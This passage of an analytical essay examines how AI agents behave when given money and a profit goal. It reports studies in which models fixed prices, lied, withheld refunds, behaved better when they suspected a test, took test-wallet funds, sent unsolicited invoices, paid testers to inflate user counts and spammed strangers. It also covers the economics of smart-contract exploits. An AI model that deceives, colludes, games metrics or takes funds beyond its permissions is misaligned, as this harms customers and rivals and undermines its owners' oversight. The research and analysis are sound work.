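Other models have varied widely in their willingness to collude. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel, while Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of these proposals and GPT-5.5 refused them all. Fable 5 also planned to supply a rival with stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Fable 5 still finished behind both other models.

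In business simulations outside the Arena, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But it tried to coordinate in more than twice as large a share of its emails as Opus 4.8 did, so email volume explains only part of the difference.

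The trend reversed again in September 2026, when Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, its opponents in four Arena games, did not collude either. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. These three made more without a cartel than the July competitors did while forming and breaking agreements, though they were also newer models.

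### Simulated customers and a single goal

The agents often recognize, or suspect, that no real people are involved. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that would cheat an imaginary customer might treat a real one fairly, much as an honest person may bluff in a card game. This is a serious objection to using the misconduct rates as forecasts.

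Awareness of a test can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test on one artificial task, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested it would be revealing. Still, it shows that good behaviour in a recognisable test may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

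The two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their net effect for a business. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic did not report whether those choices became better or worse.

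An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort its profits. Fable 5.2 remembered the paper that introduced the vending test, including how the simulation set demand for each product. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. According to 新智元, it placed only small orders, paid about 40% more than it needed to for its goods, and came twelfth with $9,628. The testers attribute only part of this result to its caution.

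Another weakness is that the instructions reward only the balance, whereas a company would normally also tell its agent to obey the law and pay valid refunds. The test is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave for careful owners. One sentence about fairness almost entirely stopped GPT-5.1 from undertreating buyers in Erlei and Meub's markets, and a similar one might remove much of the misconduct in the vending business. However, some owners do tell an agent only to make money, and the instructions never said that lying was allowed, so the test is reasonable evidence of how agents behave for careless owners.

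Differences between models matter at least as much. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had the same goal, come from the same company and earned similar amounts, but only Sol lied. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were less honest than Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 no longer colluded but still lied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Opus 5 has "no new concerning alignment properties", meaning no new worrying behaviour. That is compatible with the vending results if the emphasis is on "new", because earlier Claude models had already fixed prices and withheld refunds.

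An owner who chose a model only by its solo balance would currently pick Gemini 4 Carbon or GPT-6 Astra over any of the Claude models that lied, so competition between models does not yet clearly favour misconduct. That could change if the leading models became equally good at negotiating and stocking the machine, because the money kept by refusing a refund would then be enough to put one of them ahead.

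### Avoiding detection or avoiding punishment

Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs suggests that what the model refuses to do may depend on how easily someone could detect the action rather than how much harm it would cause, but calls this speculative and cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

Some of the models' reasoning supports the idea. Before joining a price agreement, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it, and joined after concluding that the rules did not forbid coordination. When it declined to collude, it usually seemed to do so because of the possible consequences. Fable 5 described one price agreement as offering "plausible deniability". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down similar offers, reasoning that integrity mattered more than a short-term gain.

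But detectability doesn't explain all the evidence. Fable 5 proposed its cartels in emails, which are easy to trace. Several models routinely refused refunds, even though customers notice immediately when they don't receive one. As with Michael Smith's fake streams, detection doesn't deter unless someone acts on it, and the Arena's management never did.

Training may also explain why Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud. Insurance fraud has a familiar name and is plainly a crime, so a developer may have trained the model to recognise and refuse it. A false claim about a rival's price looks more like ordinary haggling. The testers could distinguish the effect of training from that of punishment by keeping the misconduct equally visible in every run and changing only the penalty. If Fable 5 stopped colluding once management imposed fines, punishment would be the better explanation. Training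 would be the better explanation if the model kept colluding despite the fines and still refused to defraud an insurer.

### Stealing from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out according to its code. If the code has a mistake, someone may be able to withdraw money that belongs to others. The blockchain carries out the withdrawal without the owner's consent, and the thief can see immediately that it worked.

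*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Xiao, Killian and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, estimated how much such thefts would pay. The tests ran on simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost money. Ten AI models found working attacks on 207 of 405 contracts that real attackers had already exploited. These attacks were worth $550.1 million at the time of the original thefts, but the models could have learned about many of those thefts in training. On contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, three of the models produced attacks worth up to $4.6 million.

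These totals overstate what an agent could earn by searching, because every contract in the set had a known weakness. For a more realistic test, the researchers gave two models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found the same number of new ones, two, and the attacks were worth $3,694. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. The profit was therefore:

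$3,694 − $3,476 = $218

This is a thin margin for examining nearly 3,000 contracts, and it leaves out the cost of laundering stolen tokens. But the models date from 2025, and if better ones did the same search for a tenth of the price, the profit would rise to about $3,350. Competition between thieves would reduce that profit, since only the first to exploit a flaw gets the money.

The legal alternative is to report the flaw for a bounty. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, compared exploiting flaws with reporting them, assuming one contract in a thousand is vulnerable. An attacker would break even if the average flaw was worth $6,000, but someone collecting bounties would need flaws worth $60,000, because a bounty pays only about a tenth of the money at risk. At that rate, GPT-5's two discoveries would have earned about $369, and the search would have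 lost more than $3,100.

For an agent that has already found a flaw, the cost of the search no longer matters. Let V be the amount it could steal, b the share it would receive as a bounty, e the chance that it loses the stolen money, and L any further penalty. Reporting the flaw pays at least as well as theft when

e ≥ (1 − b)V / (V + L)

With $100,000 at stake, a 10% bounty and no further penalty, a thief would have to lose the money 90% of the time for the bounty to pay as well as theft on average. A further penalty of $100,000 would lower that threshold to 45%, if the agent or its owner had that much to lose. A 50% bounty with no further penalty would lower it to 50%.

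An attack is easy to verify whether the agent reports it or uses it to steal. The bounty's sponsor can test a reported attack on a copy of the blockchain, which avoids the hours of reading that wore out the curl maintainers. Reporting still pays less than stealing, because the bounty is a fraction of the balance a thief would take.

Cheaper checks can help developers remove the opportunity for theft before a contract goes into use. The two flaws exposed $3,694, or about $1.30 for each of the 2,849 contracts, slightly more than the $1.22 it cost to examine one. A developer could run the same search and repair the code before putting any money into the contract. Developers who would bear the loss themselves benefit more from this than those who hold only other people's money.

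An agent may also take money without wanting a profit. In OpenAI's test-wallet incident of June 2026, an agent took funds to finish a task. The incident suggests that removing the instruction to make money would not be enough to prevent theft, though it is not evidence that an agent would choose theft as a business. Larger bounties would give such an agent little reason to behave differently, but its owner could stop it, whatever its motive, by restricting which wallets it can use.

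## What agents have chosen when given money and a free hand

In the vending simulation, a model could cheat a supplier or fix a price, but it could not decide to sell something else. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, let three models choose their own businesses and sell to real customers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money, and the model with the smallest average loss made no sales.

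The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. Each had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agents running them could start further agents to help, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Astra lost an average of $89 per business, Fable $203 and Neon $256. These losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

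Astra came first mainly by spending little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, declined to agree to websites' terms for its businesses, and asked people for help 21 times. It also read a rule about delivery times so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs says Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that the company said this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

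Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, but Astra had the most money left after 77 hours. An investor who used that balance to decide which model to fund would keep Astra and shut down Fable, the only model that regularly found customers. Choosing models after so short a period favors inactive models over those that work, whether well or badly.

### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

Faisal describes two of the products, and the names of several other businesses suggest what they sold. The table sorts all 15 by when a buyer could probably have judged the product.

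| Business | Model | Sales | Loss | When a buyer could judge the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Day Funeral Programs | Fable | 2 | $503 | On delivery |
| Santa Picked Up | Fable | 4 | $177 | On delivery |
| Gathered Portrait | Astra | 0 | $254 | On delivery |
| DayRun Print | Neon | 0 | $311 | On delivery |
| Rescheck Desk | Fable | 4 | $134 | Perhaps never |
| Translated by Tomorrow | Fable | 1 | $104 | Perhaps never |
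| ClearLoad | Neon | 1 | $265 | Perhaps never |
| Tacky & Bright | Fable | 0 | $95 | Unclear |
| Exhibit Volume | Astra | 0 | $18 | Unclear |
| Shack Atlas | Astra | 0 | $30 | Unclear |
| Jolly Take | Astra | 0 | $81 | Unclear |
| Nolan Drawing Office | Astra | 0 | $64 | Unclear |
| Giltpost | Neon | 0 | $303 | Unclear |
| Pine & Crew | Neon | 0 | $130 | Unclear |
| Hearthwish | Neon | 0 | $273 | Unclear |

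None of the 15 is clearly a search good, meaning one that a buyer can judge before paying. Some of the unclear ones may be search goods, if they sold Christmas cards or decorations from pictures. A funeral programme is an experience good, because the family can see a sample first but can't check the names and photographs until they have the finished copy.

A translation is a credence good for a customer who cannot read one of the languages. ClearLoad, apparently a load-calculation service for buildings, is hard to judge for anyone who could not do the calculation. Rescheck Desk sold builders energy reports for their permit applications. The *Guide to REScheck Compliance* (2025) from Duchesne County, Utah, explains that applicants enter details of the building, such as its walls, windows and insulation, into the REScheck software, which calculates whether the design meets the energy code.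 They then submit the passing report with the permit application.

A builder may not be able to check such a report, but the permit office can reject it. That protection is incomplete because the software relies on whatever figures the seller enters. A seller could also specify more insulation than the code requires, and the report would still pass. Neither the builder nor the office would have reason to complain.

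Half of the 12 sales, and at least $444 of the $826 in revenue, came from the three services buyers would find hardest to judge. This looks like the predicted drift towards hard-to-check work, but it is based on only six sales, and nothing suggests that the work was poor. Builders also have an ordinary reason to buy permit reports, since they need them to build.

The agents' main difficulty was the cost of finding customers. Revenue and losses together show what each business spent:

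- Rescheck Desk spent about $450 to make four sales at an average of $79. Two more sales at no extra cost would have made it profitable.
- Same Day Funeral Programs took in the most money, $338, but spent about $841 on two sales.
- ClearLoad spent about $393 to make one sale of $128.

All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. At 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales. At the same average of $63 each, these would have brought in about $1,640, against spending of about $1,710. Selling as well as a typical business run by people would have removed nearly all of Fable's loss, not counting the cost of computing and of filling the extra orders.

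### What the rules ruled out

Andon Labs banned cold outreach (contacting strangers to sell them something). It also required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot. These rules excluded several kinds of low-value work before the models chose what to do.

The ban on cold outreach ruled out spam, which mainly harms people who never buy. The chatbot rule ruled out reselling ordinary generated text to customers who didn't know they could get it elsewhere. The delivery rule made it harder for agents to charge for work they would never deliver, but it also ruled out honest projects that take a week.

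Easy refunds make an experience good more like a search good, because the buyer can inspect it before the purchase is final. A customer who finds the wrong date on a funeral programme can get the money back. Refunds do little to reduce the incentive to do poor work on credence goods such as translations, because a customer who cannot read the translation will not know to ask for a refund.

The three-day limit also worked against content farms, which need time to attract readers, and against businesses that depend on repeat customers. The dates favoured Christmas products and anything people buy in a hurry.

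### Trials with fewer rules

People have been giving AI models money and asking them to make more since at least March 2023, when the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 and asked it to make as much money as possible without breaking the law. In the experiment, known as HustleGPT, the model proposed a website about environmentally friendly products and Fall carried out its instructions. His posts attracted investors, so the money the project raised was a poor measure of how well the business did.

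Agents in 2026 could carry out far more of the work themselves. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account, a way to take payments and an email address. They were told to make as much money as they could, "starting now". In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 from their accounts, and running the models cost another $2,800.

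The businesses sounded reasonable. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public code, xAI's Grok 4.5 to rewrite résumés, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to fix a company's landing page within 48 hours. Many buyers would find it hard to judge a code audit or a résumé, but nobody bought either, so the trial doesn't show how good the work would have been.

The harm came from how the agents looked for customers. Grok collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and emailed them so often that one recipient complained on the forum of getting about three messages a day. Qwen gave some programmers free audits, then ran into limits on its outgoing email. It switched to sending invoices, which the payment company would deliver, and billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its reasoning, Qwen called this "a legitimate sales action".

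Qwen's 50 invoices averaged $247. If each model cost the same to run, Qwen's share of the cost was about $400, so two recipients who paid without checking would have covered it. Sending unsolicited invoices can therefore be profitable even if 96% of recipients ignore them and the seller produces nothing. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices, so nobody knows whether any recipient would have paid.

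In an earlier trial, an agent tried to fake its results by paying for users. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* gave the model 24 hours, $350 and an existing iPhone app, and told it to grow the business as much as possible, "now". The agent had trouble posting on forums and setting up advertising accounts. To raise the number of users, a proxy for growth, it then arranged to pay $99.50 for 50 testers and encouraged them to buy the app. It also repeatedly emailed existing users. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

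In one approach that wasn't abusive, the agent asked the founder of a patient support group for permission to promote the app on its forum. He agreed, and when the site's bot protection blocked the agent, he posted about the app himself.

These accounts need some caution because the prompts called for immediate money or growth and did not mention honesty, which probably made short-sighted methods more likely. An agent's stated reasons may also be a poor guide to why it acted. Bottleneck Labs writes that the model "panicked" when it changed the app's price six times, but an approaching deadline would give a calm seller reason to cut prices too. The invoices, emails and bank balances are better evidence than anyone's description of the agents' motives. Developers are also more likely to publicise a strange run than a dull one, although Bottleneck Labs published the full records for every agent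 in the seven-model trial.

Almost every agent in that trial chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Like Astra's small advertising budget, sleeping saved money but brought in no customers.

### Agents that hire people

An agent with money can also pay people to do tasks that software cannot. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise such tasks. Its listings show what requesters want to buy, which is only indirect evidence of how they hope to earn money.

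Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. They sorted the ones that raised security concerns into six categories:

| Category | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating Gmail accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as someone else |
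| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library and reporting the answers |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting past authentication | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The abuse categories contain 35 listings, about 12% of the total, but Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 abusive listings, or 17%, when they tested their screening rules. Even the lower figure depends on a broad definition of abuse, since the largest category includes calls to a library and a request for photographs of a glacier, which may have been harmless.

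Referral fraud is the clearest attempt to make money. An exchange pays a bonus for each new customer, and the requester pays someone a few dollars to register. The exchange treats registration as a sign that the customer will trade, so the requester profits if the bonus exceeds the worker's fee. All five of these listings came through programmatic channels, so software could have posted them without anyone using the website.

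Of the 303 listings, 99 came through such channels, from 28 accounts. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some listings told workers to send results to an address that only a program on the requester's machine could use. This is good evidence of automation, but a person could have written the script and chosen the tasks. The site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human and none as an agent. No autonomous agents could therefore be identified, although some of the 99 listings may well have come from them.

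By the end of May, some requesters on RentAHuman had agent or bot labels. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept 779 that advertised a task. Of these, 72 had an agent or bot label and were posted under only 20 displayed names. The labels came from the site or the requesters, so they don't prove that an agent chose the task.

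The study measured what workers must do to show that they have finished, such as sending a photograph or revealing their identity. These requirements shift part of the work of verification from the payer to the worker. The study scored each listing from 0, for little or no proof, to 5, for the most demanding combinations of proof. About 56% of listings scored 4 or 5, and the share was almost the same for those labelled as coming from agents (58%) and from people (56%).

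Agent-labelled listings were more often for tasks in the physical world (75%, compared with 45% of other listings). That makes sense because agents have no bodies, but a few requesters could have produced the difference. One displayed name accounted for half of the 72 agent-labelled listings. It also accounted for 25 of the 28 that required repeated checks, so the apparent tendency of agents to request such checks came mostly from one requester.

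Few of these tasks seem to have led to paid work. In February, workers had filled fewer than 3% of the advertised places, and by May requesters had cancelled more than half of the 779 listings.

### A small economy with no prescribed strategy

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested what agents would do without being told to trade, compete or make a profit. They put six identical agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, into each of 24 simulated worlds. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to stay in the world and 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Three cybersecurity puzzles were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents received the energy only after an automatic checker confirmed their solution.

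The agents could send messages, vote and give each other energy. The standard instructions told them to survive but did not say how. In the 12 main worlds, which had paid work, they made 86 energy transfers, including loans and gifts that kept other agents from dropping out. In a separate world with no paid work, they exchanged 83 messages but transferred no energy.

The agents put some of their effort into controlling access to the work. In six of the main worlds, they elected one agent to assign the puzzles. In the other six, the winner had only a title, and the system assigned the puzzles at random. Agents made ten promises of access to work, all in worlds where the winner could deliver it, and kept four of them. Elected agents with real authority also gave themselves more of the work, and inequality rose, although puzzles went unassigned on fewer days. Baumol would have called some of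 this unproductive enterprise, because trading a vote for access to a puzzle does not solve the puzzle.

In four other worlds, energy was displayed but running out of it had no consequences. Agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matched worlds, but they still competed in elections and made 36 promises of access to work. They evidently did not need a financial reason to compete for paid tasks.

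The simulation does not show whether agents would choose worthless work, since the checker was free and paid only for correct answers. The agents also did not support themselves. In the main worlds they earned 944 units, about a quarter of the roughly 3,840 they were charged. The average agent lasted 11 days, while one that made no calls could have paid the daily charge for 12, so doing nothing would have been the better financial choice, as in Astra's case.

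### Inability, training and rules

The agents in the real-money trials mostly tried to sell small services that they could set up within hours, using advertisements or email. Only the advertised services brought in any money, and most of that came from builders who needed a permit document and families who needed a funeral programme. None of these trials found an agent that made a living, whether from worthless work or any other kind.

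Lack of ability explains much of this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including these two, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Agents have also lost money in businesses that people chose for them, so free choice of business is not the main reason they fail. The office shop that Anthropic set up in 2025 lost money in its first phase, partly because staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Andon Labs has since moved from vending machines to AI-run shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that Andon's San Francisco shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

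An agent can also turn to harmful methods because its other methods have failed. GPT-5.6 Sol bought testers after it failed to get ordinary advertising to work, and Qwen sent invoices after it reached its email limits. Fable had a working Google Ads account, which may explain its better conduct just as well as the ban on cold outreach does. The trials also used different models, so they can't show which explanation is right.

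Training is the most likely explanation for the differences between Neon, Fable and Astra, which worked under the same rules with the same budget and goal. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity", and Astra would not even accept terms of service. Neon's willingness to make things up did not help it, since it lost the most money.

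That could change as agents get better at selling. Honest and dishonest agents both currently fail for lack of customers, so the trials are little evidence of which would earn more. Rescheck Desk was two sales short of a profit. An agent that did make a profit could start to save money by entering the insulation figures carelessly, and it would be up to the permit office to catch the errors.

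## Changing what is paid for and how it is checked

A permit office that rejects careless reports makes careful work more profitable. It does this by raising q, the chance that someone discovers poor work before paying for it, in the honesty condition q ≥ (H − C) / (P + L). Buyers can also change what triggers payment, delay the payment, or raise C by making poor work more expensive to pass off as good. All of these measures cost money, and honest sellers often pay part of it.

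### Paying for results

When an advertiser pays for sales instead of views, sending it fake visitors who never buy anything earns no money. In affiliate marketing, a merchant pays a website (the affiliate) a commission when someone follows the website's link and then buys something. A cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, records which affiliate sent them.

Some affiliates fake this record. Edelman's *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud* describes "cookie-stuffing", in which an affiliate claims commission on people who never clicked its link. Suppose an affiliate plants cookies in 10,000 browsers, 2% of those people were going to buy from the merchant anyway, and the commission is $5. The affiliate collects $1,000 without bringing in any customers. A sale is a better proxy than a view, but the merchant wants sales that the affiliate caused, and those are hard to identify.

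Luck also makes paying for results expensive. Suppose that in the earlier $10 job, where good work costs the agent $4 and poor work $0.50, good work succeeds 90% of the time and poor work 70%. If the buyer pays only for success, good work is the better choice when

(0.9 − 0.7) × P ≥ $4 − $0.50

so the price must be at least $17.50. The agent then receives an average of $15.75 for $4 worth of work. Paying for results is much cheaper where poor work nearly always fails, as with a program that has to run, than where luck matters a lot, as with a market forecast.

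A seller can also achieve the result wastefully. In an experiment by Green, reviewed by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, fees for each service led physicians to overtreat patients even when they were also rewarded for good health outcomes. Needless treatment did not make patients less healthy, so it did not reduce the reward. An agent that charges for its computing time and earns a bonus for a working program would have the same reason to do more work than the program needs.

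### Paying later

In 2008, a merchant that caught a fraudulent affiliate usually expelled it and withheld the current month's commission, but wrote off what it had already paid, so affiliates had little to lose by trying fraud. Edelman suggested that merchants pay all affiliates later, which would give merchants more time to catch fraud before paying. In his example, a merchant has a 0.5 chance of catching a cheat within one month and perhaps a 0.8 chance within three.

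Suppose an affiliate buys $30 of traffic from a spyware company and claims $100 in commission on it. If the merchant pays after one month, the affiliate collects half the time and makes an average profit of $20. If the merchant pays after three months, the affiliate collects one time in five and loses $10 on average. For an affiliate that mixes honest and dishonest work, the delay also raises L, because the merchant can withhold the honest commissions it hasn't yet paid.

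Edelman's figures imply that cheats who escape detection in the first month are harder to catch later. If the merchant had the same 50% chance of catching them every month, it would catch 87.5% within three months, but Edelman's figure is 80%. Edelman also acknowledges that cheats with unusually high profit margins are hard to deter. If the traffic cost $5 instead of $30, the affiliate would still make $15 on average after a three-month delay, and the merchant would need a 95% chance of catching the affiliate to remove the profit. Cookie-stuffing and fake music plays may cost even less.

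Honest affiliates have to wait too, so Edelman proposes paying them a bonus. An affiliate that could earn 2% a month on its money needs about 4% more to make up for waiting two extra months. Suppose a merchant owes $900 a month to honest affiliates and $100 to cheats, and currently catches half of the cheats before paying them. Keeping all the cheats away would save the $50 it still pays them. A 4% bonus for the honest affiliates would cost $36, so the merchant would come out $14 ahead. But if the honest affiliates had to borrow at 10% a month, they would need a bonus of 21%, or $189, which is more than the delay would save.

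In *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears*, Edelman (2009) estimates that the best payment delay would have let a leading affiliate network eliminate 71% of fraud without reducing its profit. He calculated this figure from his model rather than measuring it in a trial, and it depends on how quickly merchants detect fraud and how impatient each side is.

Payment terms at the time left plenty of room to experiment. LinkShare paid its affiliates weekly, while Amazon paid about 60 days after the end of the month. Edelman suggested paying trusted partners sooner than newcomers. Two networks instead offered weekly payment to anyone who earned enough ($1,000 a week at one and $5,000 at the other). But high earnings are a poor sign of honesty, because a fraudster with enough bots can earn that much quickly.

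Delays in payment are especially hard on self-funding agents. An agent that costs a dollar an hour to run would spend nearly $2,200 in the 13 weeks before its first payment, and it could run out of money before it received any bonus. Long delays would therefore favour agents with savings or a patient owner, honest or not.

A buyer could delay only part of the payment, but that part has to be large enough to deter poor work. If poor work saves the agent $3.50, holding back $2 of a $10 price won't deter it even if detection is certain. With a 50% chance of detection, the buyer would have to hold back at least $7. Payments over x402 go through when the buyer requests the service, so holding money back would require an escrow, in which a third party keeps it until an agreed date. That could work for a report whose errors appear within weeks, but a security flaw may take years to come to light,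 and few sellers could wait that long to be paid.

### Separating advice from repairs

A security auditor that also sells repairs gains by finding more to repair. American doctors had a similar incentive when they bought MRI scanners and could bill for the scans. Baker's study of Medicare data, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, found that these doctors then ordered many more scans. If one expert makes the diagnosis and another provides the treatment, the first earns nothing from exaggerating the problem.

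In a laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues, separation lowered prices and reduced overtreatment by 26%, but it increased undertreatment by 19%. Overall efficiency rose by 5%, which was not statistically significant. An expert who earns nothing from the treatment has less reason to recommend too much of it, but also has no financial reason to recommend enough of it.

A theoretical model by Bester and Dahm addresses the second problem by tying the diagnosing expert's pay to the treatment's outcome. For example, a client might pay 5 for the small treatment whether or not it works. If it works, the diagnosing expert gets 3 and the treating expert gets 2. If the client reports that it failed, the diagnosing expert gets 1 and the treating expert gets 4. The client can't save money by lying, and the diagnosing expert has a reason to look carefully. But the treating expert earns more when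 the small treatment fails, so the arrangement would break down if that expert could make it fail on purpose.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer argued that separating diagnosis from treatment suits services where the second expert does not have to repeat much of the first one's work. Prescribing and selling a drug are easier to separate than diagnosing and repairing an engine, which a second mechanic may have to open again. A second software agent may only need to reread the same files, which could cost a few cents. Keeping the two agents independent is harder, because an operator could run the auditor under one name and the repair service under another, much as some x402 operators appear to have paid themselves through hundreds of wallets.

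### Random audits and second opinions

Random audits raise q without requiring the buyer to check everything, but sellers have to believe the audits will happen. Some of Edelman's clients began with a period of intensive checks, expelled the cheats they found, and then saw few new ones. This is a consultant's account of his own clients, without a comparison group. Edelman also expected cheats to turn to other merchants, who may have borne the losses his clients avoided.

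The choice of auditor also affects which violations are caught. *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing* (Edelman and Brandi, 2015) compared merchants that hired outside specialists to police their affiliates with merchants that used their own marketing staff. The specialists were better at removing affiliates that clearly broke the rules, while the in-house staff were better at removing borderline ones. A buyer that relies only on outside specialists may therefore get less protection against sellers whose conduct is borderline.

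A second opinion works like an audit that the buyer orders when a recommendation looks suspicious. It can't eliminate fraud, because if all sellers were honest, buyers would stop paying for second opinions and cheating would become profitable again.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment by Mimra and colleagues in which second opinions reduced overtreatment. The market became more efficient only when second opinions were cheap, because otherwise buyers spent too much searching for them. The threat of a second opinion had much less effect in the Swiss dentist study. When the patient said he had put his X-ray on a website where dentists gave free advice, the share of dentists recommending needless treatment fell only from 29% to 27%, which could easily be due to chance.

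AI could make second opinions cheap enough to be routine, but the theory behind them assumes that the experts work independently. In a model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, clients can't see whether an expert has made any effort, so they look for two matching diagnoses. Two lazy experts would almost never guess the same diagnosis because there are so many possible ones. But two copies of a language model may well give the same wrong answer.

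### Lists of authorised sellers

Methbot's operator could claim to sell ads on *The New York Times* because buyers had no easy way to check who was allowed to sell them. In 2017, the *Financial Times* found exchanges offering video ads in its name, although it did not sell video ads through exchanges. That year the IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, introduced ads.txt, a text file in which a publisher names the companies allowed to sell its ad space. Buying platforms can read the file and refuse offers from anyone else.

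The file takes almost no work to write or check. Most large publishers that sold ads through exchanges adopted it within about two years, partly because major buying platforms, including Google's, began to refuse unlisted sellers. When a buyer uses the file, q rises to nearly 1 for the simplest form of Methbot's lie, in which an unlisted seller uses a famous site's address.

Fraudsters then looked for ways to sell through companies on the lists. In 2020 Integral Ad Science, which sells ad verification, described a bot network called 404bot that used made-up page addresses on real publishers' sites. It took advantage of publishers that had listed many resellers and did not keep track of them.

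The lists also don't stop fake visitors or useless pages, because anyone can open a website and name themselves as its authorised seller. The made-for-advertising sites that took 15% of the spending in ANA's 2023 study could pass this check without lying. It is hard to tell how much ads.txt reduced fraud overall, because many publishers adopted it at about the same time as buyers introduced other defences. But ads.txt does show that a nearly free check can stop one kind of fraud if the largest buyers insist on it.

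### How accurate a cheap checker must be

Software can already check programs and formal proofs cheaply. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an agent can't get an invalid proof accepted by writing persuasively. But the agent can still prove the wrong thing. For example, it might prove that a program sorts customer records correctly when the buyer also needed it to keep them private.

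For a legal memo or a research plan, a buyer can ask another AI model to judge the work. This may cost a few cents, but the model will make mistakes. Let m be the checker's false-pass rate, the share of poor work that it accepts, and let a be the share of jobs that the buyer checks. Then q = a(1 − m). In the $10 job, q has to be at least 0.35, so the buyer must check at least this share of jobs:

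a ≥ 0.35 / (1 − m)

| Poor work the checker accepts | Jobs the buyer must check |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 65% | 100% |
| More than 65% | No audit rate is enough |

A mediocre checker can cost less than a perfect one, even if it has to check more jobs. An expert who never makes a mistake and charges $2 per check would have to check 35% of jobs, at an average cost of 70 cents a job. An AI checker that costs five cents per check and accepts 30% of poor work would have to check 50% of jobs, at an average cost of 2.5 cents a job.

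If the checker also rejects good work at a rate f, the denominator becomes 1 − m − f. With f at 10% and m at 30%, the buyer must check 58% of jobs instead of 50%. A stricter setting usually lowers m and raises f. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* models this choice for an advertising network that configures its fraud detector and sets publishers' pay. The network should set the two together because pay affects both how much a publisher gains from fraud and how much an honest publisher loses from a false alarm.

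### How well AI models judge difficult work

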